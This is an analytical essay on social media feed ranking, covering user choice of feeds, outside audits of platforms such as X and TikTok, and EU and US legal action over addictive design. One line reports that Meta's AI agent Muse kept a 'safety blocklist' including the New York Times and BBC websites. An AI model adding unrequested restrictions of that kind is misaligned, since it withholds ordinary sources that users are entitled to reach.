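The most practical objection is that choosing takes work. Few users will compare a dozen feeds, and fewer will check whether a feed still works as described. Defenders can reply that a user needs to choose only once if the platform remembers the choice, and that she can hand the work to a curator she trusts. Surveys require even less work from most users, because answers from a small sample shape the ranking for everyone. But whatever the options, most people will probably keep the default, so whoever sets it will decide for most users. When Meta let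 people hide like counts, nearly everyone kept the default.

Privacy is an argument against middleware but for the option without profiling. A Bluesky feed's server can record who opens the feed and when, which could be sensitive if the feed is about an illness or a banned political party. Because one service hosts so many feeds, a single leak might expose the readers of thousands of them. However, a platform's own ranking system already holds far more data about each user. A simple feed on one subject needs no user identifier, so Bluesky could send one only when the feed is personalised.

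People might also choose feeds that confirm their existing beliefs, a risk that the Twitter experiment with stated preferences raised too. But Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles, and their own experiment found that switching X's algorithm on or off had no significant effect on affective polarisation. The worry about echo chambers is reasonable but largely untested so far, since none of this work examined a large market in custom feeds, where a political party or a preacher could supply the ranking directly.

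Letting users decide what counts as good offers no good way to deal with harm to other people. Someone who enjoys false stories about a religious minority may call them worth his time, say he will return for more and pin a feed that shows nothing else. That feed would be a success by every measure of his preferences, though the people in the stories have no say in it. Users are the best judges of whether a post was worth their own time, and they have a fair claim to decide how much politics or gossip they see, but not to decide whether a story about somebody else is true. Defenders of user choice can combine it with minimum rules for everyone, as Bluesky does to some degree through moderation systems meant to reduce exposure to toxic content, but somebody other than the individual user then has to set those rules.

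## The view that outsiders must inspect the ranking system

Anyone who sets rules for social media feeds needs a way to check whether platforms follow them. So far the public has mostly had to rely on leaks or the companies' word. Facebook's weight for the angry emoji became known through leaked documents, Instagram has not published the tests that its chief cites against chronological feeds, and Bits of Freedom needed months to establish whether Meta had made a single switch permanent. Supporters of external audits, in which people who do not work for the platform examine its ranking system, argue that no promise about quality counts until someone independent can check it. What an auditor can learn depends heavily on the method.

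### Five ways to examine a feed

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | How the platform treats invented users whose behaviour the researcher controls | Real people behave differently |
| Donated feeds | What real people saw | Volunteers may be unusual, and their own habits shaped what they saw |
| Published code | Which signals and rules the company has built in | The weights, models and data are often missing |
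| Internal data | How many people saw a type of post, and what the company knew about it | Researchers need permission from a regulator or the company |
| Experiments inside the platform | What a change in ranking causes | Outsiders need the company's cooperation |

Researchers can audit a platform by creating test accounts, or sock puppets, choosing whom they follow and what they watch, and recording what the platform shows them. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) sketch an audit using two sets of accounts with the same interests, one with stated ages of 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25. Each account watches videos for up to an hour a day for 20 days. If the younger accounts see about as many personalised advertisements as the older ones, the platform is probably profiling minors for advertising, which the DSA forbids. Researchers need no access to the company's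 systems and can repeat the audit on other platforms. Solarova and colleagues favour the method but admit that researchers script the accounts' behaviour largely by intuition and that the results of such audits have been hard to replicate.

Real people can also record their feeds or download their data and share it with researchers. *Beyond access* (To, Hook and Galabo, 2026) describes one British project that supports this, the Smart Data Donation Service. A donated feed shows what a person saw, but not what the ranking system left out. If the feed is full of conspiracy videos, researchers cannot easily tell whether the donor sought them out or the ranking system kept supplying them.

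An experiment can separate the effect of ranking from the effect of users' tastes, because random assignment makes the groups' tastes alike on average. Facebook's two-year test of its quality terms used this method. Companies routinely run such experiments, but they decide which results to publish.

### Two test accounts on X

In *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) asked whether someone who followed politicians from every major party would get a balanced feed. They created two X accounts that each followed the same 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. From 3 to 31 January 2025, their software opened each account's feeds every half-hour and saved the first 35 posts. At that rate, each account would have collected about 47,000 posts from the default "For You" feed, many of them repeats.

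Politicians from the far-right AfD wrote 15.2% of all politicians' posts that month but accounted for 37.9% of the politicians' posts in the default feed. The Social Democrats, who led the government, wrote 12.5% and accounted for 1% of those in the feed.

That gap is far too wide to be explained by which half-hours the software happened to sample, but its cause is much less clear. AfD posts attracted more likes, and engagement with them roughly doubled after Elon Musk started promoting the party in December. A feed that ranked by engagement, with no political rule, would also have favoured the AfD.

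Prama and colleagues tried to separate the effect of party from that of popularity with a regression on 46,697 posts. After adjusting for views, likes, replies and reposts, each post by an AfD member was still associated with about 1.09 extra appearances in an account's feed, and each post by a member of the BSW, a left-wing populist party, with 3.97. But the full model explained only 7% of the variation in how often posts appeared, compared with 6% when party was left out. The model did not include what the posts said or which topics were in the news. The adjustment is also partly circular, since a post collects more likes when X shows it to more people. The researchers acknowledge that they could not identify the remaining causes from public information.

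A second limit is that the audit used only two accounts. They differed only in name and associated gender, and their feeds were nearly identical, so the audit in effect describes one invented person who follows dozens of politicians in almost equal numbers from left to right. Few German voters use X like that, so the audit is weak evidence of what X showed Germans in general, though it is good evidence of what X showed such a person.

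### How many posts an audit needs

Suppose an auditor suspects that a platform shows teenagers more harmful posts than adults, 3% of their feed against 2%. By convention, the auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one. These choices supply the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula for the number of posts needed from each group:

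n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97] / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

Halving the gap makes the task much harder. Telling 2% from 2.5% takes about 13,800 posts per group.

The formula also assumes that the posts are independent, as if each came from a different, randomly chosen user. Posts from one account resemble each other, because an account that lingers on one extreme diet video will soon get more. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of posts from each account and ρ is how alike those posts are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. A modest ρ of 0.05 gives these requirements for telling 2% from 3%:

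| Posts from each account | Accounts per group | Posts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3,800 | about 3,800 |
| 10 | about 550 | about 5,500 |
| 100 | about 230 | about 22,700 |
| 1,000 | about 195 | about 195,000 |

Collecting more posts from the same accounts soon stops helping. Two accounts can never provide more information than 40 independent posts, however long they run. A study needs at least about 190 accounts per group, no matter how many posts it collects from each.

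By that calculation, the German audit had a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, which is smaller than the AfD's gap of 23 points. But the calculation assumes that the accounts were a random sample of users, and the audit used two nearly identical invented accounts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), another study of Twitter's feed, cites an audit that ran 120 accounts during the 2024 American election. That is a large number for outside researchers to run, but it would still be too small for the example about teenagers.

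A platform can detect much smaller differences. If it took one random post from each of 450,000 teenagers and as many adults, it could tell 2% from 2.1%. Small differences matter when the audience is huge, so this is a strong argument for giving outsiders access to internal data. Test accounts are more useful for finding large differences and for showing that a question is worth investigating.

### What readers of X's code found

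Code audits are rare. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, cite a review of 176 studies of algorithms in which only one had inspected source code. They examined the version of X's software that the company published in September 2025, about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to what produced it, until they reached an endpoint inside the code or something X had not released. They also checked whether the live system could reach each component.

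One of their examples is a reply by a user who pays for X's blue badge, shown to someone who doesn't follow that user. Some of its path is completely visible, while other parts are missing:

- **Age.** The software drops any post more than 48 hours old. Both the rule and the number are in the code.
- **Prediction.** The author's badge is one of the inputs to the model that predicts engagement. X did not release the model, so readers cannot tell whether a badge helps.
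- **Weights.** The code contains 30 weights, all set to zero. X stored the real values elsewhere.
- **Adjustment.** The software multiplies the score by 0.75 because the post is a reply and by 0.75 again because it comes from a stranger. That leaves 56.25% of the score, unless X has changed the default values.
- **Filtering.** If X has switched them on, four filters remove posts that its language model, Grok, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The release includes neither the model nor its instructions.

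Bekavac and Mayer found 13 such dead ends in code that the live system can reach. They also found 36 references to settings X had removed, in parts of the 2023 software that no longer run. A hasty reader could easily have reported these as current practice.

Even incomplete code gave outsiders information that no test account could have provided. In 2023, X multiplied the scores of posts by paying users by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 those multipliers no longer ran, but the paid badge had become an input to the ranking model. An investigator therefore knows to request specific evidence, such as the model's scores for matched posts with the badge switched on and off.

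The code also shows that Grok can label each post as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code describes the label as for metrics only, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that used it for ranking. However, the software can log how many posts of each kind a viewer received, and the release does not show whether X has turned this logging on or which other systems might read the log.

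Critics of X's releases are right that code without data or weights cannot show what a feed does to people. The code can still help a regulator who can demand the rest decide where to look. X has since published one of the missing pieces, the weights, but for a rewritten system that Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse.

Even if X published everything, outsiders could not confirm from the published code that X was running the same code. Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository that Bekavac and Mayer studied had received only two substantial updates after its first release. The growing use of language models creates a second problem. Grok may label the same post differently when an auditor asks it again, so auditors would need the stored labels as well as the model. Auditors can also learn little from a label's name. Files from Meta's AI agent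 Muse contained what the agent treated as a "safety blocklist", which included the websites of the *New York Times* and the BBC.

### The yearly audit that platforms pay for

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires every platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit each year. The auditors check whether the platform has met its duties under the Act.

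The platform picks the auditor, usually a large accounting or consulting firm. In the first round, published in late 2024, the auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than historical financial accounts. They could inspect documents and samples of code, watch staff carry out a procedure, interview managers, ask third parties for confirmation, or repeat a procedure themselves. Solarova and colleagues argue that these techniques suit systems that change only when someone deliberately changes them. An approval process that works in March will probably still work in April, but a ranking model can change in that time because it keeps learning from new data.

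They compared the audit reports for four platforms. On the rule that users must be able to choose between ranking options, the auditors did the following:

| Platform | Auditor | What the auditor checked | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Whether recommendations changed after a user changed the options | Favourable |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Whether the options were present and easy to reach | Favourable |
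| TikTok | KPMG | Whether the options had worked throughout the audit period | Unfavourable: not enough evidence |

On their own, the audits' conclusions tell a reader more about the auditors than about the platforms. TikTok got the worst result, but its auditor, KPMG, asked the hardest question and admitted that it could not answer it. EY reached its favourable conclusion about Facebook and Instagram in two nearly identical reports.

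The Dutch case over the feed without profiling is another reason for doubt. EY found that Facebook users could select and change their option "at any time" and that it was "directly and easily accessible". In October 2025, the Amsterdam court concluded that the option was hard to find and that the apps did not keep users' choices. The audit covered the year to June 2024, and Meta may have changed the design after that. Still, a small campaign group, mainly by using the apps, exposed a fault in a feature that a professional auditor had approved.

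Many people would blame this on the platform paying the auditor. Solarova and colleagues warn of "audit capture", in which auditors who depend on a client's money become reluctant to find fault. The DSA tries to prevent this by barring firms that have recently sold the platform other services related to the audit, limiting an auditor to ten consecutive years and forbidding fees that depend on the result.

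Auditors sometimes give bad reports to the platforms that pay them. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe how FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the company again refused to verify the age of everyone who visits its site. This counts against the claim that platforms can simply buy a good report, but it also shows that a bad report does not by itself change anything. A platform must respond in writing to the auditor's recommendations, but it can decline to follow them if it explains why, and the European Commission then has to decide whether to act.

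Changing what auditors do would probably help more than changing who pays them. A state-funded auditor who only checked that a menu existed would have approved Facebook's menu too. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to run long-term test accounts in addition to their interviews and document checks. The accounts would show whether a setting still works weeks after a user chooses it. Even then, audits would not cover content quality unless someone made it a requirement. Scott and Jahangir note that the reports establish only how companies perform against the risks listed in the Act, not whether they are keeping users safe.

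### Researchers' requests for internal data

Independent researchers used to get much of their data through tools that the companies offered voluntarily. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Article 40 of the DSA instead gives researchers two legal rights to data. They can ask a very large platform directly for public data, such as posts anyone can see. To get internal data, they must first persuade a national regulator to approve them and their project.

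The regulator in the platform's home country makes the final decision on researchers' applications for data. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Applicants must show that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can keep the data secure. The data must be necessary for studying risks to the EU as a whole, and the researchers must publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can then ask for changes, go to mediation or appeal, according to the law firm Matheson.

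*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a team's application for TikTok's data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and the company's internal moderation guidelines. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Two of the three researchers had taken part in a pilot of the process. After about 80 working days, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria. All three researchers worked at universities, but they failed to prove that they were eligible because they had sent documents in a language that the regulator does not accept.

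The applicants blame themselves more than the regulator. They had treated the application like a request for a research grant, when it was a legal procedure whose outcome a company could challenge in court. They advise involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. That is sensible, but it favours rich universities and slow-moving topics, since an election will be long over before anyone sees the data.

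Other applicants have had little more success so far. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in a conference talk on 16 September that none had yet been approved, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* by Bruns (2026), who attended the talk. Researchers also have to guess what data to request. The law requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these underdeveloped and superficial.

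A platform that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for failing to give researchers access to public data and for two other breaches, which concerned its advertising archive and its paid blue badge. It has also opened several other proceedings over researchers' access. The Commission has therefore begun to enforce the right to public data. Internal data would be far more useful for auditing ranking, but the right to it has yet to produce a dataset. If no application for internal data had succeeded by September, no platform had yet faced a formal request that it could refuse.

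### Permanent comparison groups

A company could spare outsiders some of this work by publishing the results of its own experiments. *Better Feeds*, a 2025 report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposes that platforms always keep some randomly chosen users on an older version of the feed for at least a year. Staff could compare these users with everyone else to see the combined effect of a year's changes. The platform would publish the overall results, and an independent auditor would check them. The institute also wants platforms to disclose the data and weights behind their ranking, how they measure long-term value to users, and which metrics they use to judge the teams that build the feed.

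The experiment's required length is one of the proposal's main strengths, because the damage in Facebook's test of its quality terms took more than a month to appear. Under the proposal, a platform could not stop the experiment early because of good initial results, or withhold the results if they looked bad by the end.

Comparison groups have weaknesses too. People in both groups have friends in common and read the same creators, who write for the ranking that most users have. If a new ranking led publishers to write angrier headlines, the comparison group would see them too, and the experiment would understate the harm. The company would also choose what to measure, and it could report faithfully on visits and satisfaction for years without ever measuring the accuracy of content. An auditor should therefore be able to add outcomes to measure, as well as check the company's calculations.

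Sarah Cen and Devavrat Shah took a more formal approach in *Regulating Algorithmic Filtering on Social Media* (2021). They consider rules that require feeds to be similar in two specified situations. For example, a regulator could require that two users who differ only in their politics receive similar posts about vaccines. An auditor needs only the two feeds to check compliance, not the code, the weights or anyone's private messages.

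The difficulty is to decide how different is too different. Cen and Shah answer this by imagining the most gullible user possible, whose beliefs depend entirely on the feed. If even this user would not reach noticeably different conclusions from the two feeds, the platform passes. Applied to the share of posts of one kind, and with a 5% risk of failing an innocent platform, their test comes down to a simple comparison. The platform fails if:

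(share in feed A − share in feed B)² > 2 × 3.84 × p × (1 − p) / n

Here p is the average share across the two feeds and n is the number of posts in each. With 3,800 posts per feed and an average share of 2.5%, the platform fails if the shares differ by more than about 0.7 percentage points. It would pass with shares of 2.2% and 2.8%, and fail with 2% and 3%.

Cen and Shah also show that a platform can follow such a rule without losing much if it has enough varied content to choose from. More variety within each feed makes two feeds harder to tell apart, so the platform can keep many of the posts it wants to show.

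The test assumes that posts are independent draws, which is a problem, as it is for the sample-size formula, when they come from a few accounts. It also measures similarity, not quality, so two feeds equally full of clickbait would pass. A regulator could address this by comparing a platform's feed with one that already meets a standard, but would first have to specify what such a feed looks like.

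### Secrecy, gaming and privacy

Companies treat their ranking formulas and experiments as trade secrets. Bekavac and Mayer accept that no large platform will disclose everything, but point out that outsiders cannot tell which omissions are justified. Trade secrecy is a better argument against publishing the details than against inspecting them, since a regulator or auditor can read confidential material without releasing it. The DSA already works this way, and platforms publish audit reports with the confidential parts removed. The public has to trust the auditor about those parts, which is harder when the auditor's published methods seem inadequate. X's decision to publish its ranking weights also weakens the claim that doing so would be too damaging for any platform.

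Secrecy is easier to justify where people would exploit what they learned. A spammer who knows the exact threshold at which a filter acts can stay just below it. The case for keeping ranking weights secret is less clear. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, making tricks easier raised the quality of posts but left the user slightly worse off. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the weights and measured outcomes, but show the thresholds of spam and abuse filters only to auditors.

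Platforms can game audits as well. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution until it was over. A platform that could identify test accounts could show them an unusually clean feed, or it could improve its ranking only while an audit was under way. Feeds donated by real users are a useful safeguard because a platform would find those users hard to single out.

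The privacy objection deserves the most care because internal data may include what people watched late at night or whom they messaged. Data that an academic collected from Facebook users through a quiz app has already ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Platforms told the EU that researchers could not be trusted with sensitive data, though Weller noted that some platforms regularly sell the same data. This makes their motives suspect, but the data is still sensitive. Many questions about ranking require only totals, such as the number of teenagers who saw a certain kind of video, and regulators could approve requests for totals faster than requests for individual records.

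When researchers do need individual records, the protections make their findings hard to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to forbid researchers from sharing the data with anyone outside the team, including peer reviewers. A platform could then dispute the findings using data that scientists outside the team could not see. Regulators could reduce this problem by letting a second team repeat the analysis in the same secure system, but that team would presumably have to pass the same vetting first.

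## The view that the law should impose duties and damages

An auditor who finds a fault in a feed cannot make the platform fix it. Supporters of legal duties doubt that anything less than a fine or a damages award will make the platform act, because the fault may earn it money. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, trace manipulative and addictive design to business models that depend on engagement, and want consumer law to restrain such design.

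European law sets duties in advance, and a regulator can fine platforms that neglect them. American law relies mostly on lawsuits, brought by the injured person or a state after the harm occurs. By December 2026, the European Commission had accused TikTok of design failures three times without reaching a final decision. Two American juries had found that Meta's platforms harmed young people, and Meta had agreed to pay most US states at least $12 billion.

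### A duty without a number

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the "systemic" risks of their services at least once a year, including risks that come from the design of their recommender systems. These risks fall into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression
- harm to elections, public debate or public security
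- harm to public health, children, or people's physical and mental well-being

Article 35 then requires the platform to reduce the risks it has found, which may mean changing its ranking. The measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), the legal researcher Cecilia Isola argues that effectiveness must be judged by outcomes. If the risk is that users see one harmful video after another on the same theme, the measures should make such sequences rarer and shorter.

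The Act does not specify how rare or how short. This lets the Commission act against a design that nobody had thought of when the law passed. But a platform cannot be sure in advance that it has done enough, and the Commission has to build a separate case about each risk.

### Three findings against TikTok

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online. TikTok settled the part on advertising transparency with binding commitments in December 2025, but the parts about design took longer.

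On 6 February 2026, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It argued that a constant supply of new videos puts users on "autopilot", which resembles the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. It also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it, that its reminders to stop were too easy to dismiss, and that its parental controls required time and skill from parents. The Commission thought TikTok would have to change its basic design, for instance by phasing out infinite scroll and adapting its recommender system.

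The second finding, on 24 July, concerned children's accounts. A child can make an account public, which lets people without a TikTok account see the child's posts, and TikTok may recommend posts by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user (IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026)).

The third, on 6 November, concerned the ranking itself. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind TikTok recommends, and the Commission found that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced the danger this poses when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told reporters they believed it was the first enforcement action anywhere against a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

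Investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day". One such video is harmless to most people, but officials argued that hundreds in a row can harm a vulnerable viewer. They also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as how long they watch.

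TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge it by every available means. In November it again accused the Commission of making "fundamentally inaccurate" statements and said that its app gives users direct control over what they see.

All three findings are preliminary. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. It can then impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, does not publish its revenue, but it reportedly hoped to reach $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk Under the DSA*). The maximum fine on that revenue would be about $11 billion.

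The evidence for the November finding is hard to assess from outside. Officials said they had obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. The strength of the video evidence depends on how many accounts the videos came from, but the Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. Amnesty International's own tests are consistent with the finding. In some, a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicide, in under an hour.

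Lisa Dittmer describes that research in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026). She welcomes the case but thinks the law wrongly puts the burden of proof on regulators, who must show that a platform has broken the rules without first having set clear standards, and who start from reports that the platform wrote. She wants binding design standards that companies have to show they meet. She also complains that the process is slow, and TikTok is still under no order to change its ranking almost three years after the investigation began.

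### Counting the wrong videos

TikTok acknowledged in its 2025 risk report that recommendations can narrow what a user sees and that repeated viewing may harm well-being even if every video follows the rules. It calls such material "Concentrated Content". Its main safeguard is "dispersion" models, which are meant to stop the feed from showing too many similar videos in a row.

Isola criticises how TikTok decided that this defence works. The company put repeated exposure into a broad category of "Online Engagement Risks" and gave the category a single rating for children and adults together. It rated the risk "Medium-High" before any countermeasures and "Medium" after them. The evidence for the lower rating included the number of videos TikTok had removed for breaking its policies on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges.

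Removals are the wrong thing to count because they don't reflect how repetitive a user's feed is. Suppose a girl watches 40 dieting videos in an evening and none of them breaks a rule. TikTok removes nothing, and its removal figures would be the same if she had seen one dieting video and 39 about football. TikTok could double its removals or stop them altogether without changing what she saw. The report also does not specify how much repetition the dispersion models allow.

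A better test would count how many videos on one sensitive theme each user sees in a session, then compare users who have the dispersion models with users who don't. TikTok has had a group it could have used for this comparison. According to an internal review obtained by Bloomberg, the company excluded about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of those users was a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

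His death exposes a problem with the permanent comparison groups that the Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends, although it does not show whether the withheld changes would have helped him. Keeping some users on last year's feed is reasonable when the new feed only reorders sports clips, but much harder to defend when the company believes the change protects people. A rule that required comparison groups would need an exception for safety measures, or an independent person who could end the experiment early.

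### An off switch for addictive features

On 11 November, five days after the TikTok finding, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace one of the EU's main consumer protection laws. Its Article 17 recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for daily use and some interactions with AI can encourage compulsive use. It would mainly require companies to provide a way to turn such features off.

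The Commission had considered a stricter rule that would have switched these features off by default. It rejected the rule partly because of the disruption to business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness, But Still Want Users To Do the Work*, objects that the decision makes people protect themselves from techniques that companies design and test to keep them watching. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal so tedious that people came to resent the privacy law.

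The evidence on defaults supports her, since far more of Meta's users hid like counts when hiding them was the default. The Commission's own case against TikTok also raises a problem for the proposal, since in February the Commission faulted TikTok for relying on tools that users dismiss and parents struggle to set up.

She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. This evidence is weaker because it counts only people who chose to respond and already favoured action. Someone who likes autoplay while cooking could fairly object to a ban, but a default-off rule would let her turn it back on, so the argument from choice supports either default. The choice of default matters because companies and critics both expect it to decide how many people end up with autoplay.

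The proposal would also ban ten deceptive practices outright, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. This might stop a company from hiding the off switch or nagging users who have used it to change their minds. The Commission could investigate widespread breaches itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. However, the European Parliament and member states had not yet taken positions by mid-November, and the law would not apply until 12 months after it came into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

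### Kaley's case and Section 230

American plaintiffs have to get past Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields internet companies from liability for what other people post. If a stranger's video persuades a teenager to starve herself, she generally cannot sue the platform for publishing it.

A 20-year-old woman whom the court called Kaley sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap over the design of their platforms. Her lawyers argued that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay had addicted her to social media as a child and worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found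 it to blame for social media addiction* (2026). The day before, a New Mexico jury had sided with the state in a separate case about children's safety on Meta's platforms and set a $375 million penalty.

Meta and Google asked the Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in June, and both companies appealed in July. Meta maintains that no single app can be blamed for a teenager's mental health. One of YouTube's main arguments at the trial was that it is not a social media platform.

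The appeals will probably test how far design can be separated from content. Autoplay works the same way whether the next video is about kittens or calorie counting, so a lawyer can attack it without mentioning any video. But an endless feed keeps people scrolling only if its content interests them. Meta has similarly argued that Kaley was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms themselves (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*).

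Both sides have a point, since autoplay and the video itself can each make a feed harder to stop watching. One person's history cannot separate the two effects, but an experiment could do so by showing the same videos to two groups, only one of which has autoplay.

Ranking is harder to challenge in court than autoplay, because a ranking system exists to choose posts, and it is difficult to explain to a jury why a choice was bad without explaining what was wrong with the posts. American appeals courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 covers recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a court in Philadelphia allowed a mother to sue after TikTok recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The judges treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, drawing on the Supreme Court's view in *Moody* that a feed can express a platform's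 judgement. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a court in Richmond ruled that Section 230 did protect Facebook's ranking. Under the reasoning in *Anderson*, a platform that calls its feed its own speech to gain constitutional protection from regulators may weaken its protection from lawsuits.

On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled on an appeal by Meta and other companies that wanted to stop thousands of similar federal lawsuits. The court said it could not hear the appeal yet because Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not give a company immunity from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). This left open the hardest question, whether Section 230 protects the companies from liability in these cases. They can still win on that defence later, but they may first have to hand over documents and face a jury.

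Kaley's $6 million award is trivial for Meta or Google, so the number of cases matters. There were about 2,400 federal suits, according to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026). If every one ended with an award that size, the total would be $14.4 billion. Many would surely fail or bring in less, but a company could prefer to settle even without expecting the worst.

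### Settlements instead of rulings

Four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Eight days later, the company settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories without admitting wrongdoing. It will pay $12 billion, plus about $5 billion if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable restrictions and payments.

Under its settlement, Meta will give users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can change, and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. (Shahid, 2026, *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*). It will also hide like counts from teenagers by default and let them switch to a chronological feed. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports criticism that the terms leave infinite scroll in place and rely too much on parents.

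An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute welcomed the outside check but noted that the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Parents would then have to rely on the states to tell them whether Meta was keeping its promises.

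Supporters of the Meta settlement see real gains. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids or a Digital Rights Risk?* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said the settlement contains many of the protections the group had sought across the country. The settlement also commits Meta to specific design changes, while the EU's case against TikTok has not yet secured such a commitment.

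Daphne Keller, a lawyer who studies platform regulation, worries more about how the states obtained these rules. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026), she argues that settlements let governments obtain rules that the First Amendment would forbid them to enact, and that the public, including the children affected, has no chance to object. She could find no precedent for a company paying officials a bonus if they impose its rules on its competitors. TikTok copied the idea in September, agreeing to pay Alabama $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle too. In return, Alabama accepted product changes that Keller considers weaker than Meta's.

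Settlements have also delayed the rulings that would show what the law requires. A second Los Angeles trial was due to start in the autumn, but Meta settled during jury selection on 30 October, and Snap, the only defendant left, settled with two teenagers on 2 November (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). No second verdict therefore followed Kaley's in that court, and other platforms still don't know whether an appeals court will accept the theory behind hers. Texas settled separately with Meta for $1 billion, but New Mexico and Florida stayed out of the states' deal with the company and could still force a ruling.

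### Making platforms disclose, or pay

Minnesota passed a milder law in 2024, due to take effect in July 2025. It requires platforms to explain how they assess the quality of content and how they use those assessments in ranking. The law is unusual in addressing quality directly, but it does not define quality or specify how much weight platforms must give it. A platform that gave quality almost no weight could therefore comply by saying so. Even that disclosure would be useful to advertisers, journalists and a regulator deciding what to investigate.

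Disclosure laws can also conflict with the First Amendment. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation, because those parts forced companies to take positions on contested subjects. Minnesota is outside the Ninth Circuit's jurisdiction, and a law that asks platforms about their methods is easier to defend than one that requires them to define hate speech. But the more specific the answers a law requires, the more it resembles the California law.

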